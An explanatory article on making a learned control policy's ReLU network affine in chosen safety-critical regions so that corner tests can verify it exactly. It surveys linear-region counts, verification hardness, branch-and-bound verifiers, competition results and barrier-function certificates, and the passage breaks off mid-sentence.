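# Making a learned policy affine in chosen regions so that its safety can be checked exactly

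## Policies made of linear pieces, and what an exact check is

A control policy is a function that maps the observed state of a system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, to an action, such as a motor setting. Engineers often train a neural network to compute this function, commonly with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the network to favor those that earn more reward. A high average reward is weak evidence that the network never chooses a dangerous action in some rare state, and no number of trial runs can cover every state. One remedy is to restrict the network beforehand so that it computes a single affine function, Ax + b (a linear map plus a constant), in a chosen part of the state space. Some safety questions about infinitely many states can then be answered by arithmetic at a few points.

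### A cart that must not pass a line

Suppose a cart on a straight track has position p, in metres, and velocity v, in metres per second, and must not pass p = 4. The pair (p, v) is the state. The action u is the acceleration that the motor applies, and the policy is the rule that turns (p, v) into u. Each action changes the cart's motion and therefore its state, and the new state determines the next action. This feedback between the policy and the system is called the closed loop. *Closing the Loop* (2026) formalizes it in discrete time, with a set of initial states, a set of goal states and, for each time step up to a horizon T, a set of unsafe states.

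The requirement p ≤ 4 is a hard constraint if no trajectory may ever violate it. Reinforcement learning mostly uses soft constraints, which subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. As Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr point out in *POLICEd RL* (2024), a penalty encourages the policy to respect the constraint but does not guarantee that it will.

### A policy with two units

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(z, 0). It is on when z is positive and off otherwise. Here is a policy for the cart built from two of them:

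h₁ = max(v − 1, 0)

h₂ = max(p + v − 3, 0)

u = 1 − h₁ − 2h₂

The motor pushes forward at 1 m/s² by default. Unit 1 reduces the push once the cart exceeds 1 m/s. Unit 2 reduces it more strongly once p + v, the position the cart would reach in one second at its current speed, exceeds 3 metres.

Each unit switches between off and on along a straight line in the (p, v) plane, and the two lines divide the plane into four parts. Within each part, each max equals either zero or its argument, so u is an affine function of p and v. For example, when unit 1 is off and unit 2 is on, u = 1 − 2(p + v − 3) = 7 − 2p − 2v.

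| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Where | Action u |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | v ≤ 1 and p + v ≤ 3 | 1 |
| on | off | v > 1 and p + v ≤ 3 | 2 − v |
| off | on | v ≤ 1 and p + v > 3 | 7 − 2p − 2v |
| on | on | v > 1 and p + v > 3 | 8 − 2p − 3v |

The activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off, and a linear region is a set of inputs that share a pattern. The formulas for neighbouring regions give the same output on their shared border (at v = 1, both 7 − 2p − 2v and 8 − 2p − 3v equal 5 − 2p), so the policy is continuous as well as piecewise affine.

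The same principle applies to larger networks. For a network with one hidden layer, weights W₁ and W₂, and constants b₁ and b₂, fixing the pattern replaces the ReLU step with multiplication by a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The output is then W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which is affine in x. Each further layer adds another diagonal matrix and another affine map, so the output stays affine.

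Depth changes the shape of the borders. A third unit could take the first two as inputs, with h₃ = max(h₁ + h₂ − 1, 0). It switches along v = 2 where only unit 1 is on, along p + v = 4 where only unit 2 is on, and along p + 2v = 5 where both are on. These three straight stretches form one line that bends exactly where it meets the earlier units' lines, and it raises the number of regions from four to seven. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that deeper units behave this way apart from exceptional choices of weights. They also prove that the set of inputs with a given pattern is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

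A shared pattern guarantees a single affine function, but a network can also be affine across several patterns, because units can cancel. For example, max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) equals z everywhere, although its pattern differs between positive and negative z. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a six-unit network with seven patterns but only three distinct affine functions. They also count six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, so region counts from different papers may not be comparable. *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022), the source of the restriction algorithm, states that a common pattern is necessary and sufficient for a network to be affine on a region. The condition is sufficient, which is enough for a guarantee, but it is not necessary.

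### Polytopes and their corners

A polytope is a bounded convex region with flat faces, such as a segment, a polygon or a box, and its corners are called vertices. It can be described by a list of linear inequalities, which define its faces, or by a list of its vertices. For example, the inequalities 3 ≤ p ≤ 4 and 1 ≤ v ≤ 2 describe a rectangle in the cart's state space, just before the line. The same rectangle is the set of all weighted averages of its vertices (3, 1), (4, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). The two lists can differ greatly in length. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces and 2ⁿ vertices, which is 14 faces and 128 vertices in seven dimensions, and 40 faces and 1,048,576 vertices in twenty. A simplex, the n-dimensional version of a triangle, has only n + 1 of each.

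The vertices matter because an affine inequality holds on a whole polytope exactly when it holds at every vertex. The proof is short. Let g(x) = c·x + d be affine, and let w₁, …, wₖ be the vertices. Any point x of the polytope is a weighted average

x = λ₁w₁ + … + λₖwₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₖ = 1.

Since the weights sum to one, the constant d distributes over the terms, and

g(x) = λ₁g(w₁) + … + λₖg(wₖ).

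An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if g ≤ 0 at each vertex, then g ≤ 0 at x. Conversely, the vertices belong to the polytope, so a vertex where g > 0 is a violation.

Boundedness is part of the argument. The half-line p ≥ 0 has a single corner, at 0, where p ≤ 1 is true, and the inequality is false at p = 5. (Some authors allow unbounded polytopes; here the word always means a bounded one.)

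For the cart, each unit is either on or at the threshold, where the formulas agree, throughout the rectangle above, so u = 8 − 2p − 3v there. Suppose the motor must brake by at least 1 m/s² everywhere in the rectangle, that is, u ≤ −1. At the four corners u equals −1, −3, −4 and −6, which is enough to prove that the requirement holds for every state in the rectangle.

The same test can fail badly on a function with a kink. Consider a simpler cart whose action is its velocity, so that the state is p alone, with this policy:

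u = −1 + 4·max(p − 3, 0) − 8·max(p − 3.5, 0)

The cart must never move forward when p is between 3 and 4. The policy gives −1 at both p = 3 and p = 4, so both corners pass. But at p = 3.5 it gives +1, which drives the cart towards the line. This happens because the second unit is off on one half of the segment and on for the other. Such a unit is called an unstable neuron. Splitting the segment at 3.5 and testing each half separately would expose the violation. The same method works for any ReLU network, one linear region at a time, and the computation it needs depends on the number of regions.

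### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that checks whether a network f maps every input x in a set X to an output f(x) in a set Y. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys verifiers and classifies them by soundness and completeness. A sound verifier reports that a property holds only when it does. A complete verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a false violation. A verifier that is sound and complete, and always finishes, gives the right answer every time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines the terms differently. There, reporting a false violation makes a verifier unsound rather than incomplete, and completeness includes finishing in finite time. A verifier that meets all these requirements is sound and complete under either set of definitions.

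The one-dimensional cart shows how a check can fail to be sound or complete. Testing only the corners of [3, 4] is unsound because it passes a policy that breaks the requirement. Bounding each unit separately is sound but incomplete. On this segment the first max lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so these bounds place the action between −5 and 3, although its true range is −1 to 1. A program that uses them cannot prove that the speed never exceeds 2, so it has to answer "unknown" even though the property is true. For a function already known to be affine on the polytope, the corner test is both sound and complete, which is what "exact" means here. This exactness holds for real-number arithmetic. Rounding in floating-point hardware is a separate problem, which Liu and colleagues leave out of their survey.

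### Three things "safe" can mean

People call a learned policy safe, or verified, on the strength of quite different facts:

- **Affine form:** the network is one affine function throughout the region.
- **Output condition:** its actions obey some inequality everywhere in the region.
- **Closed-loop safety:** the system under the policy's control never enters the unsafe states.

Whether the policy is affine in a region and whether it meets the output condition depend only on the network, so anyone with the weights can check both. Closed-loop safety also depends on how the system moves and where it starts.

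The accelerating cart has the first two properties on its rectangle but not the last. At p = 3.9 and moving at 2 m/s, it has 0.1 m left to stop, which requires a steady deceleration of 2²/(2 × 0.1) = 20 m/s². The policy brakes by at most 6 m/s² in the rectangle, and by less below 1 m/s, so the cart crosses the line. A better policy might have braked sooner, but no policy can stop a cart already at p = 4 with positive velocity from crossing. For systems with this kind of inertia, *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) therefore guarantees safety only for trajectories that enter a specially shaped region in front of the constraint.

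A policy can also violate its output condition and still be safe in closed loop. The velocity-driven cart violates its condition between p = 3.25 and p = 3.75, but it never passes the line if the policy acts continuously. If it starts at p = 3.5, it creeps towards 3.75 and gets no further, because beyond that point the policy drives it back. An output condition is usually a sufficient condition for closed-loop safety, chosen because it is easy to check.

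ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows that the distinction matters in practice. Researchers compressed the large decision table of an early prototype into 45 ReLU networks. These became a popular test for verifiers, which mostly checked output conditions such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, command a turn". Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead analysed the closed loop, working backwards from near-collisions to find the states that lead to them. They found collisions even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to each command and an intruder that flies straight.

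Connecting a condition on the network's output to the behavior of the closed loop takes a separate proof. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, in which a network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which damages the kidneys at high concentrations. The output condition is that the current concentration, plus the largest rise the proposed dose can cause, stays below the toxic limit. A network verifier can check this condition because it is linear in the dose. A proof written in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical arguments, then shows that any dosing rule that meets the condition keeps the concentration below the limit for any number of doses. The proof uses a simplified model of the body, so the guarantee applies to a real patient only as far as the model fits. Some verifiers can also handle the system and network together, and *Bridging Control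 with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on certifying closed-loop properties such as stability in this way.

### Restricting the network only where safety is decided

Over most of the track, a mistake wastes some time or energy, and a flexible policy is worth having. Whether the cart crosses the line depends on what happens in the last stretch before it. The idea is therefore to choose a polytope in that stretch, force the network to be a single affine function inside it, and leave the network free everywhere else. Such a polytope is a restricted region, and one placed in front of the unsafe states, where the policy must push the state away from them, is a buffer. Balestriero and LeCun provide an algorithm that makes the network affine in the chosen region, and *POLICEd RL* provides a theorem that extends the result of a test at the buffer's corners to the closed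 loop. A blunter approach, described in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), uses controllers that are constant on every cell of a partition of the state space, which removes the need to verify a network but restricts the policy everywhere. The affine restriction is milder even inside the buffer. As Bouvier (2024) explains in *An Overview of "POLICEd RL"*, it fixes the form of the policy there but leaves training free to choose the values of A and b, so a policy that is affine in the buffer can still drive the cart over the line.

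## How many linear pieces a trained policy has

Checking the one-dimensional cart policy between p = 3 and p = 4 takes only two corner tests, one for each linear region, or piece. A policy for a simulated robot may have a hundred units and more than a dozen inputs, and there may be far more pieces in the region where its safety must be checked. The theoretical maximum number of pieces is enormous. Trained networks have far fewer, but the number still grows very fast with the number of inputs.

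### The largest possible number

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches along a flat surface: a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, and a hyperplane in general. With two inputs, the first line splits the plane into two regions. The second line crosses the first once, which divides it into two stretches, and each stretch splits an existing region, giving four. The third crosses two lines, has three stretches and brings the total to seven. For n units and d inputs the total is

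1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this formula from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky. It is a maximum, but every network whose hyperplanes are in general position (roughly, no two are parallel and no more than d meet at a point) reaches it exactly. Sixty-four units give 2,081 pieces with two inputs, 679,121 with four and about 5.1 billion with eight.

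With more layers, the count depends on the weights. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ pieces, because each unit is either on or off. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove a sharper bound for layers of n₁, …, n_L units. It is the sum of

C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L ≥ 0 for which each jₗ is at most d, at most nₗ, and at most nₖ − jₖ for every earlier layer k. Roughly, jₖ stands for the number of units that are off in layer k. The more units are off, the fewer independent numbers reach the later layers, and the less those layers can subdivide the piece.

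The two-input cart policy with its third unit has d = 2, n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 1. The terms for j₁ = 0, 1 and 2 add up to 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, which is the number of pieces the policy has. The last term is 1 because both earlier units output zero in the part of the plane where they are off, so the third unit's input is constant there and it cannot split that part.

Montúfar and colleagues show how depth can multiply pieces, with a construction they describe as folding. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two units that computes

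t = max(2x, 0) − max(4x − 2, 0).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so each value of t below 1 occurs at two values of x. A kink that the next layer creates at one of these values of t therefore appears at two values of x. Ten such layers have 20 units and produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, while 20 units in one layer produce at most 21.

For d inputs and L layers of n units each, with n at least 3d, Serra and colleagues prove that some choice of weights gives at least

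(⌊n/d⌋ + 1)^(d(L − 1)) · (1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d))

pieces, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. With four inputs and four layers of 16 units, that is about 6 × 10¹¹, roughly 900,000 times what the same 64 units can reach in a single layer. Depth does not always help, however. When there are at least as many inputs as units, a single layer can reach more pieces than several equal layers with the same total.

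### What training produces

These maxima describe the best possible weights for making pieces, and training does not look for such weights. Hanin and Rolnick study the average instead. For networks with random weights and constants, they prove that a sufficiently large cube of volume V in the input space contains on average at most

V · (T·N)ᵈ / d!

pieces, where N is the total number of units (at least d). T depends on how steeply the units' inputs vary and how tightly their constants cluster, and the bound has no separate term for depth. The reason is easiest to see along a line. A new piece begins wherever the weighted sum z of some unit crosses zero, so a unit creates many pieces only if its z swings back and forth across zero many times. Folding arranges this deliberately, but random weights rarely do. For the whole input space, a less rigorous argument gives about Nᵈ/d! pieces, close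 to the one-layer formula.

The theorem also covers trained weights, but T could grow during training, so Hanin and Rolnick counted pieces as networks trained. They first trained networks with three layers of 32 units to classify handwritten digits, and counted pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. The average stayed near 96, one piece per unit, throughout training. They then trained networks of the same shape to memorize random labels for random points in the plane, a task that rewards complexity. These networks began with about 96²/2 = 4,608 pieces, and training raised the number by no more than a small constant factor. By the lower bound above, other weights in the same network would give more than 44 million pieces.

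Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted every piece in the whole input space of small trained classifiers. Networks with four layers of 16 units averaged about 624,000 pieces with four inputs and 5.03 million with five. The one-layer formula gives 679,121 and 8.3 million for a single layer of 64 units, so for these networks it is a much better guide than the maximum for deep networks. But the formula still gives discouragingly large counts for states with many dimensions. For 128 units, it gives 8,257 pieces with two inputs and about 1.5 trillion with eight.

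### Pieces along the path of a learned policy

A policy might differ from a classifier because it repeatedly returns to some states and could benefit from finer control there. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training creates more linear pieces around those states. The experiments used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on four simulated locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer). They covered 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 units in one to four layers, and trained each shape five times for two million time steps per run.

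To count pieces, they joined the successive states of an episode with straight segments and computed every point where a segment crosses from one piece to another. Density is the number of crossings divided by the path length and by the number of units.

The result depends on the path. Cohan and colleagues first counted crossings along the fully trained policy's path under each earlier version of the network. On HalfCheetah, their main example, crossings and density both rose gradually by about 50% during training. They then followed each version along its own path. Crossings started near zero and rose to a plateau, but the paths also grew longer, and density fell towards its value on the final path. Paths made by random actions had densities in the same range. Training therefore does not concentrate pieces strongly around the states the policy visits.

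Density also varied by only about 30% either way between network shapes, with deeper networks somewhat denser. Along random straight lines through the origin, the number of crossings per unit stayed roughly constant during training, consistent with Hanin and Rolnick's result of about one per unit. A line can have many more pieces than this. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) bounds the number on any line by (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1), which is 274,625 for three layers of 64 units, compared with about 192 at one crossing per unit.

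Some of these patterns depend on the task and the training method. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, density along the fixed final path also rose, but density along the current path did not fall. With SAC, another reinforcement learning algorithm, density began high and dropped sharply before rising. Networks trained to imitate finished HalfCheetah policies earned similar rewards with far fewer crossings and no general rise, so a policy's performance does not determine how many pieces it has. Cohan and colleagues suggest that the initial weights or the order in which the network receives states may explain the difference.

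### Counting exactly

Testing a grid of sample points would miss small pieces, so exact methods compute the pieces from the weights. The simplest, which Hanin and Rolnick use, starts with the whole domain as one piece and adds the units one at a time, from the first layer to the last. The new unit's z is affine inside each existing piece, so the unit splits a piece exactly when z is positive at one corner and negative at another.

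*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) draws the pieces on a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. The program finds every point where the first layer's lines cross one another or the edge of the slice, connects neighbouring points into a graph, and finds the closed loops that bound the pieces. It then uses each piece's affine function to draw the next layer's lines inside that piece, and repeats the process for each later layer. For a random one-layer network with 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs, it found 132,000 pieces in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves extending the method efficiently to higher-dimensional slices for future research. A slice can show what the pieces look like, but it cannot certify a region with more dimensions,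 because almost every state in that region lies off the slice.

In higher dimensions, programs can find the pieces by moving from each one to its neighbours. Gaines and Bi start from any input, whose activation pattern gives one linear inequality per unit. A linear program, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear inequalities, identifies which of these inequalities form faces of the piece. Crossing a face switches one unit and leads to a neighbouring piece, and the search continues until it finds no new pieces. Gaines and Bi prove that, apart from exceptional weights, the average number of faces is at most 2d, whatever the width and depth. Each piece therefore has few neighbours, and the difficulty is the number of pieces. On a house-price network with eight inputs and 128 units, they stopped at 8 million pieces without finishing the search.

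Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, speed up the walk by working layer by layer. Later layers subdivide each piece independently of the others, so many processors can work at once. Their counts cover a bounded domain for each network:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Pieces | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, from a verification competition | 2 | 4 × 256, 2 × 16, 1 × 8 | 280,217 | 77.6 |
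| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 × 50 | 39,835 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander policy | 8 | 2 × 64 | 734 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin policy (formation flying) | 8 | 2 × 256 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 |

Two other recent tools failed to finish TaxiNet or Rejoin within an hour. The LunarLander policy has as many inputs and units as the house-price network, whose count of linear pieces had passed 8 million when the search stopped. Much of the difference between the two networks' counts probably comes from the domain, since one count covers a bounded set and the other covers the whole space.

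The number of units also limits exact counting. Serra and colleagues counted all the pieces of digit classifiers with hundreds of inputs, but those networks had only 22 units, so at most 2²² (about 4.2 million) patterns. Yarbrough and colleagues note that counting is #P-complete in general, even with one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. The formula for one layer avoids this difficulty only because it assumes general position.

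In practice, "exact" counts also depend on a numerical tolerance. The counting program in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026), for example, discards any piece too thin to contain a ball of radius 10⁻⁶.

### The count that a safety check needs

A safety check has to cover the pieces inside the region where the property must hold, and the total across the whole input space can be a poor guide to how many there are. Hanin and Rolnick point out that multiplying all of a network's biases by a positive number c stretches every piece by that factor and leaves the total unchanged. With c = 100, a box around the origin that contained thousands of pieces may contain only a few. A network with trillions of pieces can therefore have only one in the stretch in front of an obstacle, where a network with a far smaller total can have many.

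Counting crossings along a path can also understate the number of pieces in a region. Suppose a one-layer network has eight inputs and nine units for each input, and each unit switches at a different value of its input within a box. The 72 units cut the box into a grid of 10⁸ pieces, but a straight path through it visits at most 73. So the modest number of crossings that Cohan and colleagues found does not rule out a huge number of pieces in the surrounding volume. A well-trained policy also seldom visits the states just before a constraint, which a check must cover. Cohan and colleagues found similar densities on random-action paths, which suggests that pieces are not unusually dense around less visited states, but they did not measure density near unsafe states.

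The number of pieces depends heavily on the size of the region. Halving every side of an eight-dimensional box divides its volume by 256, and Hanin and Rolnick's bound falls by the same factor as long as the box stays large enough for their theorem to apply. For a small region, counting the unstable neurons, the units that switch somewhere inside it, is more useful. A region with k unstable neurons contains at most 2ᵏ pieces. In a one-layer network with eight inputs, ten unstable neurons allow at most 1,013 pieces, however many units the network has in total. If a region has no unstable neurons, it contains a single piece, and one corner test covers it.

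Even an accurate count of the pieces is only an upper limit on how many a check must examine. A check can stop at the first violation, and a bound on the network's output may be enough to check many pieces at once. Some properties need checking in only part of the region. For barrier functions, whose zero level marks the border of a safe set, the search in *SEEV* (2024) enumerates only the pieces that may touch that border.

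## How far exact verifiers get without restricting the network

For networks with a handful of inputs, the best current verifiers often check a safety property in seconds or minutes, because they can cover many linear pieces with a single bound. An engineer with such a network can leave it unrestricted and run the verifier. On other networks the same verifiers run out of time, and network size doesn't reliably predict which networks these will be.

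### Why the worst case is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be confirmed quickly with a suitable hint. Here the question is whether the network violates the property anywhere, and the hint is an input where it does. "Complete" means that every problem in NP translates into this one, so a method that was fast on all ReLU networks would give a fast method for all of NP, which most computer scientists doubt exists.

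3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true and false can be assigned to a list of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c". In the translation, each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The example clause fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, so the unit max(b − a − c, 0) outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The sum of such units, one per clause, is the number of failed clauses.

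The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1. The expression max(x, 0) − max(2x − 1, 0) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so its sum over all variables is zero only when every input is 0 or 1. The clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes both sums zero. With v variables and c clauses, the network needs c + 2v units in one hidden layer.

SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the annual verifier competition VNN-COMP, contains networks of this kind with up to 100 variables and five times as many clauses. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four programs gave the right answer on all 100 networks, with time limits averaging about 100 seconds per network. NP-completeness means that no verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP, but it does not make any particular network slow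 to check.

### Bound, split and prune

The one-dimensional cart shows how a modern verifier works. Its policy is

u = −1 + 4·max(p − 3, 0) − 8·max(p − 3.5, 0),

and the property to prove is that the speed never exceeds 2 m/s when p is between 3 and 4, so u must stay between −2 and 2. Bounding each unit separately gave a range of −5 to 3, which proves nothing.

The verifier starts by finding a range from l to r for the weighted sum z that enters each unit. For unit 1, z = p − 3 runs from 0 to 1, so the unit never switches off and its output is simply p − 3. For unit 2, z = p − 3.5 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the unit is unstable. The verifier encloses its bent graph between two straight lines:

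0 ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Here it equals 0.5(p − 3). Substituting both lines into the policy gives

−1 ≤ u ≤ 4p − 13.

The lower bound is now good enough, but the upper bound reaches 3 at p = 4, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If unit 2 is off, then p ≤ 3.5 and u = 4p − 13, which is at most 1. If unit 2 is on, then p ≥ 3.5 and u = 15 − 4p, which is also at most 1. Both cases satisfy the property, so it holds on the whole segment.

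A better line would have made the split unnecessary. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below max(z, 0), so the verifier is free to choose the slope. With α = ½ the upper bound becomes

u ≤ −1 + 4(p − 3) − 4(p − 3.5) = 1,

which is the true maximum. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. This is the α in its name, and the β stands for a way of feeding the decisions made at each split back into the bounds.

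On a larger network the cases form a tree, and the method is called branch and bound. The verifier prunes a case as soon as its bounds prove the property, and otherwise splits it again. It usually also searches for an input that violates the property. With k unstable neurons, the tree has at most 2ᵏ cases at the bottom. Each of these fixes the whole activation pattern, so a linear program can decide it exactly, and the method is complete given enough time. It is practical when pruning happens high in the tree, where one bound covers many pieces.

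Verifiers can also split the input region into small boxes, which suits networks with few inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of these boxes at the same time. To find the minimum of an affine bound a·x + b on a box, the verifier takes the lower end of each coordinate whose coefficient is positive and the upper end of each one whose coefficient is negative. In twenty dimensions this takes 20 choices, so the verifier does not need to list the box's more than a million corners.

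### Results from the competitions

Each instance in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organizers run every program on cloud machines of equal cost, and award 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and most benchmarks had a total time budget of six hours or less. Thirteen programs took part. Ladner and colleagues report these totals:

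| Program | Instances solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for violations and computes bounds but never branches. Judging by its score, nearly half of the instances need no branching. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

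In the previous year's competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95% (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The two shares are not directly comparable, because the main track had only 16 benchmarks in 2025. The solved share also depends on how the benchmark proposers chose their instances, since only some of them removed those that a simple bound could prove.

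More than half of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved in 2026 came from image-recognition benchmarks. It settled only 123 of 200 instances on two small vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, but all 18 on VGG16, which has 138 million. The comparison is not entirely fair, because transformers contain nonlinear operations besides ReLU and the proposers of the transformer instances had filtered out the easy ones. But it does show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

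Verifiers that are sound in theory can still have bugs. In one 2025 benchmark, all 50 instances had a hidden violation. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and another program, CORA, did so for 18. In 2026 the organizers judged that 94 of NeuralSAT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one of α,β-CROWN's.

Rounding also causes errors. On a cruise-control benchmark in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted 16, while Vibecheck refuted 17, so they must have disagreed on at least one instance. Neither lost points, because under the rules a counterexample that misses the violation by no more than 10⁻⁴ is not penalized, but it also cannot overturn another program's proof. The corner test for a network already known to be affine takes a few lines of arithmetic, so it leaves less room for programming errors,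 but it is just as exposed to rounding.

### Control policies and their certificates

Control networks are small by the competition's standards, and α,β-CROWN has solved every instance in several benchmarks built around them. In the table, the results for ACAS Xu and cersyve come from Kaulen and colleagues, and those for the other two benchmarks come from Ladner and colleagues. The time limits are averages from 2026.

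| Benchmark | What the verifier checks | Inputs | Solved | Limit per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories for aircraft | 5 | 186 of 186 | 116 s |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 12 of 12 | about 90 s |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 80 of 80 | under 30 s |
| LinearizeNN | An image-based taxiing controller | 4 | 60 of 60 | 15 min |

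Exact verifiers have improved a lot since researchers first posed the ACAS Xu questions, when answers took between seconds and days and some runs never finished.

The taxiing controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. An image has too many pixels for input splitting, so the benchmark joins the controller to a second network that generates the image. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine programs settled all 60 instances, but one of them, SobolBox, only samples points, so its proofs are not sound. SuperSimple settled only 15, so most instances needed splitting. The results cover only images the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

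This benchmark is especially relevant to affine restrictions because of the property it checks. Its authors approximated the controller by a different affine function in each of many regions, and asked whether the true output stays within a fixed margin of it:

Ax + b + lower margin ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + upper margin.

One approach leaves the network unchanged and proves that it is nearly affine, whereas a restriction would make it exactly affine. An engineer could then run a corner test on the affine function and allow for the difference between that function and the network. If the fit is close enough, this gives much of the benefit of a restricted region without retraining.

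The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that falls at every step, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl with friction. If V falls everywhere in a suitable region except at the target state, the system settles at that state. The verifier combines the policy π, the dynamics f and V into one expression, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x), and checks that it is negative. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true instances, so success on such problems depends heavily on the choice of verifier. The dynamics are a small ReLU network that approximates a quadrotor, and the proofs apply to that approximation.

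Barrier functions serve a similar purpose for safety. A control barrier function B is at least zero only at safe states. Wherever B ≥ 0, some allowed action must also satisfy

(rate of change of B) + αB ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant (unrelated to the slope above). As B approaches zero, the condition limits how fast it may fall, and at zero it must not fall at all. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 can therefore stay safe forever. The word "can" matters, because the condition says only that a safe action exists, and something still has to choose it.

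Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check this condition when B is a neural network. They divide the state space into simplices, compute affine bounds on B, its gradient and the dynamics in each simplex, and combine these into an affine bound on the whole condition. If the bound is inconclusive, they split the simplex across its longest edge and try again. Splitting also works for their networks, which use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU and so have no linear pieces to count.

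The tests covered six systems with two to four state variables and ran on a desktop computer with an older graphics card. For networks with two layers of 64 units, the quickest check took 1.7 seconds and involved 1,432 regions. A general-purpose solver called dReal needed 635 seconds for the same network. A larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time on it. The slowest check took 2,147 seconds, or about 36 minutes. It involved 3.03 million regions, about 2,000 times as many as the quickest, although both networks had two layers of 64 units. The slowest case appears to be the cart-pole, a cart balancing a pole, which is the only system with four state variables. This suggests that extra state variables and harder dynamics can add far more computation than extra units.

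### Unstable neurons and the effort of a check

A region with k unstable neurons has at most 2ᵏ cases, and these neurons are also the only source of looseness in the bounds. Their number is therefore a better guide to how much work a check takes than the total number of linear pieces. The upper line for an unstable neuron lies above the true output by as much as r·|l|/(r − l), and later weights can magnify this gap. For unit 2 of the cart, the gap is 0.25, which, multiplied by the weight of 8, becomes an error of 2 m/s.

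A benchmark called ReluSplitter isolates this effect. It takes an existing network and makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function that the network computes. One way to do this is to replace a sum z by

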